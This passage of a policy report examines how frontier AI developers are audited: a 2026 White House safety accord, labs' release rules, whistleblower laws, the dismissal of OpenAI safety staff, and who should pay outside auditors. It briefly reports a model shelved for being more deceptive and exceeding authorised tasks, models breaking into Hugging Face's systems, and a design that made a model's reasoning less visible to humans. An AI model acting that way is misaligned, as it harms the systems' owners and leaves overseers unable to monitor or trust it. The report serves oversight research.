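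Schuett thinks internal audit could find risk management practices that do not work, such as a threshold that nobody tests for. It could also give the board a more accurate picture than executives do, since they have reasons to present their own work favourably, and employees could bring concerns to it. He sees it as part of a wider system in which internal and external auditors coordinate. An internal auditor who has spent two years following a developer's monitoring system could tell an outside firm where to look during a three-week visit.

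He concedes that internal audit may not be enough but calls it an obvious first step. Some evidence from other industries suggests that good internal audit departments are worth having. Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found that management misconduct was less likely at American companies with better internal audit, after controlling for the quality of their boards and external auditors. This correlation may arise because honest managers are more willing to pay for good auditors. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of AI developers, and there are too few developers for such a study to settle much.

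The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit department, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta are listed, does not. A company with such a department may still have no one auditing model safety. Traditional departments spend much of their time on financial controls, purchasing and information security. Schuett's proposal would require a developer to add training, testing and release decisions to the audit plan and to hire people who understand them.

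### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a document that applies a version of this structure to frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, including a page of signatures. It is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

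The signatories were Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
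2. **An internal team.** The company must "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that any problems are put right.
3. **An outside assessor.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the people who run the controls and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that problems are put right.

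The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them in the meantime.

The board committee is the most useful part of this structure. Like the IIA standards, it lets auditors report a finding to someone other than the executive whose product they have criticised. The provision for an internal team is much looser, and doesn't specify who appoints the team's leader, who sets her pay or whether she may inspect everything. It also makes the team responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. Checking that engineers have made a repair is ordinary audit work, but if the team designs the repair, it will later have to review its own work.

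The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, even though the accord requires each company to bring in an outsider. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

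Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The administration now has an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed the first dates with them. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out those dates.

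By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

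The order of these steps matters because an audit needs criteria. Each company will write the standards its auditor applies, and it could hire the auditor a month before writing them. Its board committee could then hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything. The White House also described hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas under the accord the auditor would assess whether the company's monitoring works. This may be loose drafting in a press statement. But if the new wording is meant literally, the auditor would help run the controls, and a firm that does that should not later certify them.

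Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. A-LIGN, another audit firm, also calls for rules in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from rules that favoured established auditors, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord. Several laws on AI audits define independence, so the drafters could easily have found a definition.

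Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a more favourable view. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions unanswered. The companies had promised very little of this jointly before, and a public promise with a date gives journalists and employees something to hold the companies to. In January they will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, though it will be harder to tell how good the auditor is.

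### Who can delay a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published rules on release decisions before the accord. The table summarises documents from 2024 and 2025, which the companies revise often.

| Company | Who decides | Who outside management has a role | Position of the safety reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the evidence before the company goes ahead | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the safety policy and must tell the board about serious breaches |
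| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and the board can reverse a decision | The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to company leaders, who appoint its members |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | The safety framework names no directors or outsiders | Company executives lead the councils |

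Anthropic's arrangements come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says what safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Under the 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, neither the trust nor the board had to approve a release. But both learned of the decision in time to object, and the trust's power to appoint directors made its objections difficult to ignore. The Responsible Scaling Officer has real authority but is not independent in the auditors' sense. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who is plainly competent to judge a model but also helps lead the research that produces it.

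OpenAI has the strongest formal check of the three. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group examines evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. Company leaders can reject the recommendation, but the Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon computer science professor Zico Kolter, can then intervene. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay launches. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. The staff who do the detailed review depend on management, while the committee that can overrule management meets only from time to time and relies on what others tell it.

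The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names three bodies that might review a response plan: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and compliance. Shane Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, has led the first, and the laboratory's chief operating officer has co-chaired the second. These councils may well challenge product teams hard, but their members are colleagues of the people they challenge, and the framework does not make clear what happens if the councils and senior executives disagree.

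All three companies describe their committees in more detail than they describe the everyday management of safety staff. A researcher's candour may depend more on the person who writes her annual review than on a board committee she has never met. None of the three documents requires the board's consent before management can dismiss an internal reviewer, as the IIA would for a chief audit executive. The accord's board committee would add most at Google, where it would presumably have to be a committee of Alphabet's board.

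### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

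The decision shows that internal tests at a leading developer can stop a commercial launch, which is some evidence against the common suspicion that no model ever fails them. OpenAI gave up the planned release of a flagship model in a very competitive market and said publicly that the model was not good enough. Someone's challenge to the release therefore had what SR 11-7 calls influence.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is much weaker evidence that the reviewers were independent. Under OpenAI's framework, company leaders make the release decision. They might have wanted to launch and given way to a safety team that insisted on holding back, or they might have read the results and no longer wanted to sell the model. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so a company with no separate reviewers might also have held it back. OpenAI was also under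 unusual scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reviewers' independence is tested harder when they find a problem that threatens the public more than it threatens sales.

Events earlier the same year suggest the opposite. Duball relates a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident, and that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. That account comes from leaked correspondence and may be incomplete. Together, the two episodes suggest that OpenAI's internal reviewers had more influence when the company was paying more attention to safety. Formal protections are supposed to prevent roughly this kind of variation. Records of cases where the safety group recommended delay and leaders disagreed would be more informative than either episode.

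### What reviewers lose by standing apart

Separating reviewers from developers makes it harder for reviewers to stay informed, and this problem is unusually serious in AI. Much of what people know about a frontier model is unwritten and goes out of date with the next training run. Researchers who built the model know which results looked strange, which test has a bug and which safeguard somebody added in a hurry. A reviewer who moves to an audit department gradually loses this knowledge, and colleagues may stop mentioning such things to her in conversation, so she has to accept explanations that she can't check.

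Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how much less the separate reviewers know about the model. In an invented example, a model has 100 serious faults. Its developers would find 90 but, because they want to launch, would report only 60% of those, or 54. Separate reviewers would find only 70 but report 95% of those, or about 67, so separation would work better. If the reviewers knew so little that they found only 50, they would report about 48, and the company would do better to leave the review to the developers. The two arrangements would be equal if the reviewers found about 57.

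Bank regulators responded by dividing the work. SR 11-7 accepted that developers and users might be best placed to do some of the testing, provided that an independent person critically reviewed it and did further checks. It treated independence as a way to get the incentives right rather than an end in itself. If the developers in the example ran the tests and handed over all the raw results, separate reviewers might recognise 80 of the faults and report 76. This depends entirely on the reviewers getting the raw results, including those from tests the developers abandoned.

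Companies can also move people between the two jobs. A researcher might spend two years in internal audit, where her recent technical knowledge would be useful, and then return to development. The 12-month rule would at first keep her from auditing her own former work, which in frontier AI may cover most of what she understands best. Her expected return creates another difficulty, because the people whose work she criticises may later choose her next project. A senior auditor who does not expect to return to development could sign the report, while the researcher explains the technology.

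The objection is weaker against internal audit than against a separate testing team. An auditor can discover that someone changed a threshold after a failed test, or that an alarm went unread for nine days, without understanding a model's internals, though she does need that understanding to judge whether the original threshold made sense. A developer could reasonably keep its best technical reviewers close to the models, in a safety team with its own leadership, and have a smaller and more distant group check whether managers listen to those reviewers. Members of both groups would still be employees, and probably shareholders, of the company they were assessing.

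## Protecting people who report unwelcome findings

A reporting line to the board gives an employee somewhere to take an unwelcome finding. It doesn't stop her managers from punishing her for it, because they usually still control her job, pay and next project. If she expects punishment, she may soften the report or never write it.

### What an employee can lose

Dismissal is the most visible penalty, and a company can often attribute it to something other than the unwelcome finding. People who assess frontier models handle secrets every day, and many will eventually break a confidentiality rule, which gives the company a reason to dismiss them. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner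 replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said that he had written a memo criticising the company's security. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts whether OpenAI dismissed him for the alleged leak or for his criticism.

A company can use shares to keep people quiet for longer than it can use a salary, because people can still hold shares after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff 60 days to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the only events at which they could sell that equity. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But such a threat can deter people even if the company never carries it out. For example, a researcher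 with $3 million in shares who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing them if she speaks faces an expected loss of $300,000.

Confidentiality agreements may also discourage staff from going to the authorities. Whistleblower Network News reported in 2024 that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, and that five lawmakers had written to OpenAI to ask about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz published, the lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI itself followed the practices it required of its suppliers, including strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers.

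Penalties short of dismissal are harder to prove because they can have ordinary explanations. A manager can pass over an awkward reviewer for promotion, leave her out of a launch meeting, or withdraw her access to a model on security grounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. This is one man's impression, but it shows how researchers could become careful about what they publish without anyone losing a job.

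Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported an early attempt to protect AI employees who raise concerns, an open letter from more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, they pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to protect employees who went public after other routes had failed.

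### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside with Redwood Research. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

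After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", called this a breach of trust, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

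The investigation reportedly began after a September article in The Information, a technology news site, about a design in OpenAI's Astra model that made its reasoning less visible to humans. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team then called the three researchers to meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

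Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they published on 8 October, denied that they were the source of the article. They had addressed it to the company's safety oversight bodies, and wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. The reasons they say OpenAI gave them differ:

- **Korbak** says the company told him, aloud and not in writing, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
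- **Balesni** says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning visible. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **Wang** says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had access to the inbox for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

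Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that they followed the working norms of the time. That is not quite the same as saying that they broke no written rule. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but plenty of people use them for privacy. Greenblatt was working at Redwood at the time, and Redwood was METR's partner in the investigation, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. The contents of the messages matter more, but neither side has published them.

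For outside auditors, uncertainty about the dismissals may matter more than who was right. An evaluator depends on someone like Korbak to explain the logs, find documents and point out what she should have asked. The three researchers write that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but an employee who doesn't know whether a frank call with METR could get him fired has an obvious reason to say less. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. One of those recommendations was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which OpenAI could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

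Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's published report on Hugging Face is a partial exception, although METR could write it only because OpenAI had given it access. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. The first fear has not come true. METR published a critical review of OpenAI's internal monitoring later in October, and OpenAI named it among its assessors in November. The second fear seems better founded, because those assessors have narrower access than Altman promised in September.

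Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they sent 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. Members of Congress can embarrass a company with such a letter, but they need a subpoena to compel an answer.

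### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter.

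SB 53 also makes it harder for a company to defend a pretext in court. The employee need only show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. In a dispute like OpenAI's, the company would have to produce evidence that the employee mishandled information and persuade a judge that it would have dismissed her even if she had never raised a concern.

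New York's RAISE Act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general labour law. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, broadened in January 2025, applies alongside SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been pending since May 2025 and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

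| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| New York, general labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Breaches of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
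| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Supervisors, senior officers, directors or government agencies |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws, including conduct that defeats their purpose | The employer, national authorities or EU bodies, and the public in limited cases |
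| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a supervisor |

None of these laws lists outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report. SB 53 probably covered Korbak because of his job, but it would not have protected him for talking to METR, even about a catastrophic risk. To be protected, he would have had to tell the attorney general or his own superiors. A legislature could close this gap by adding auditors to the list of recipients, or at least those the developer has engaged.

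Evaluators have little protection when they report unwelcome findings themselves. A METR employee who works inside OpenAI is not OpenAI's employee, so SB 53 does not stop OpenAI from ending her access after a critical finding. California's AB 1405 addresses retaliation by an audit firm against its own staff, not retaliation by a developer against an evaluator. The EU directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so it may protect some evaluators. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on a developer's most serious risks, but SB 53 leaves them out.

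Lawful but unsafe conduct is the hardest for whistleblower protections to cover. An engineer might discover that nobody monitors the agents used in training runs, which no law specifically forbids. In New York or Illinois, she would be protected in reporting this if she reasonably believed it was a substantial and specific danger to the public. In California, the danger would have to be catastrophic, unless the developer had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking that promise would be illegal, but this requirement also gives developers a reason to promise less.

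Staff who work on ordinary AI products need different protection. An analyst who finds that her employer's hiring tool rejects more women than the law allows could not use SB 53, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegal conduct to the government or a superior. If she found only that the tool was inaccurate for everyone, she would probably have no protection under either law.

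These laws also help mainly after the damage is done. A researcher who wins her case after two years has still gone without her salary, her shares and her access to the model for that time, and future employers may have heard the company's version of events. The laws have geographic limits too. A researcher in San Francisco can probably send a report to the AI Office, but European law may not help her if her employer then dismisses her in California.

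### Safe harbours for outside researchers

An AI company can't fire outside researchers who test its systems without a contract, but it can sue them or close their accounts. Many terms of service forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which researchers have to make in order to test them. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for companies to offer both this and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend such researchers' accounts.

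OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all offered some legal protection for security research. They borrowed the idea from software companies, which have long invited outsiders to report bugs, and it works best for bugs such as one that exposes other users' data. It may not cover a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or that a screening tool gives older applicants lower scores. Longpre and colleagues also objected that Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that discretion could deny protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass it.

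Public authorities give outside researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it wasn't written for tests of bias or deception. Even a generous safe harbour would give outsiders no more access than ordinary users have, so they would still depend on insiders to tell them about unreleased models.

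### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. The same day, Korbak and two other researchers published a letter that ended with nearly the opposite advice. They urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

Events at OpenAI lend some support to the case for leaving. According to the House Democrats, two employees warned before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the company reportedly ignored them. They seem to have been right about something important. Constantin reports that in late October OpenAI said its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If managers ignore warnings like this, a safety team's main effect may be to reassure customers and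 recruits that somebody is dealing with the risks.

People who leave can also attract attention that an internal memo would not. After the Hugging Face breach, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with dire warnings about the technology, and lawmakers took notice. Others who leave could join outside evaluators, which are short of qualified people. Some people have already moved the other way. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before they joined OpenAI. But a former employee who became an evaluator and kept her shares would have a financial interest in the company she was evaluating, and she would still owe it a duty of confidentiality.

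She would also no longer see the evidence. Insiders run the tests that outsiders hear about later, if at all, and internal testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff can also put pressure on a company collectively. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed a petition for slower development of the most advanced systems. Their signatures mattered largely because the companies still needed their work.

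The effect of resigning on principle depends largely on who replaces the people who leave. Suppose four members of a ten-person team would refuse to approve a weak risk report. If those four resign and the company replaces them with people like the other six, the team will approve the next weak report unanimously. Resignation works better if the company cannot easily replace the people who leave, or if their departure alarms regulators enough to act. Neither is certain when companies can offer new recruits so much money.

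The case for staying at the company is strongest for a reviewer whose objections reach the directors and are recorded, because nobody outside the company can do her job. It is much weaker for a researcher whose warnings stop at a manager who wants to launch, and weaker still if she could lose her job for explaining the problem to METR.

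## Who chooses and pays the outside auditor

An outside auditor has no job at the developer to lose, but she probably wants its next contract. Whoever can award or withhold that contract has some influence over what she writes. Changing who pays doesn't remove that influence, but may shift it to someone with less interest in a favourable report.

| Arrangement | Who can punish candour | Conflict it creates |
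|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | Auditors compete to be lenient |
| Developers pay into a pool, and someone else assigns the auditor | The pool's managers, or developers that stop contributing | Auditors may try to please the managers |
| A regulator chooses and pays | Ministers or legislators who control the budget | The government may be promoting or buying the AI |
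| Donors pay | Donors, and any developer that controls access | Findings may drift towards what donors already believe |
| An insurer assesses a risk that it covers | The developer, by moving to another insurer | The insurer gains by keeping bad findings out of court |

Under the White House accord, each developer chooses and hires its own auditor. Some laws forbid fees that depend on an audit's result. Brundage and colleagues support that rule but think it is not enough, because an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for hiring them.

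### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a High Court scheme has required heavily polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and files a report. The scheme already had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. It typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), while doing the tests properly cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of them.

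Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put about half the plants, picked at random, into the new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

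- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
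- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. In that system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

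Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which brought the rate of false reports down to about 5%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, though. In the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

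About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

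The way the regulator enforced pollution limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear the regulator. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

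### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately, so they tested it as a package. As a result, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Accuracy pay started a year after the other parts, and the pollution reported by auditors in the new system then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That suggests accuracy pay had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time, so some other change could be responsible.

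The parts also seem to depend on one another. If the fund had raised fees without checking any readings, auditors could have kept the extra money. With back-checks alone, each plant could still have looked for an auditor known to be lenient. A randomly assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees still couldn't have afforded the tests. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part would have little reason to expect the same results.

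Whether the results would carry over to AI depends largely on whether someone can repeat the auditor's work. Hiring tools are fairly close to the Gujarat case in this respect, because a second team can use the same records to recalculate the rates at which a tool selects men and women. If a market has enough vendors and audit firms, a regulator could copy most of the Gujarat scheme, including the random assignment of auditors.

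Frontier AI differs much more from the Gujarat case. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, and each pollutant had a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for deception by a model, and two honest evaluators may get different results, so paying them for accuracy could mean paying them to agree with the checker. Random assignment would also be awkward with so few evaluators, since it might send biosecurity specialists to test the monitoring of AI agents. The threat of a check may also have less effect on an evaluator who sincerely reads ambiguous evidence in a client's favour than on the many Gujarat auditors who were apparently making up their figures.

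Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to get to know a client. A version of the scheme for frontier AI might assign a suitable team to a developer for two or three years and have a second team re-examine a sample of the first team's evidence and conclusions. Nobody has tested this. It would also need a regulator willing to act on the findings, because the plants that cut their pollution in Gujarat were the ones most likely to face penalties.

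### Credit ratings

Bond ratings are a second case, with far more money at stake but no experimental evidence. A company that wants to borrow pays a rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite two attempts to measure the effects of this arrangement. One, by Strobl and Xia, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

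Griffin and Tang studied one rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that did great damage in the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The difference between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades.

Bond ratings provide a cleaner comparison, because Standard & Poor's changed who paid for its ratings in 1974. Until then it charged investors, while Moody's already charged issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's had been giving the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's. After it began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, and other changes in the 1970s may have contributed. Still,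 the three studies and the Gujarat experiment all suggest that assessors are more lenient when the organisations they assess choose or pay them.

In 2008, an agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required bond issuers to pay upfront. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee until it liked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. An AI developer that pays its evaluator a fixed fee is in roughly the same position.

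AI auditors could instead charge the people who rely on their reports, as Standard & Poor's once did. Brundage and colleagues mention businesses that use AI in high-stakes work as possible payers. A hospital would want to know whether a diagnostic model misses tumours and would have no reason to prefer a favourable result. But it might not pay to find out whether the same model could help someone build a weapon, since most of the harm from the weapon would fall on other people.

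### Pools and public money

Under a pooled fund, AI companies still pay for audits but do not choose their own auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

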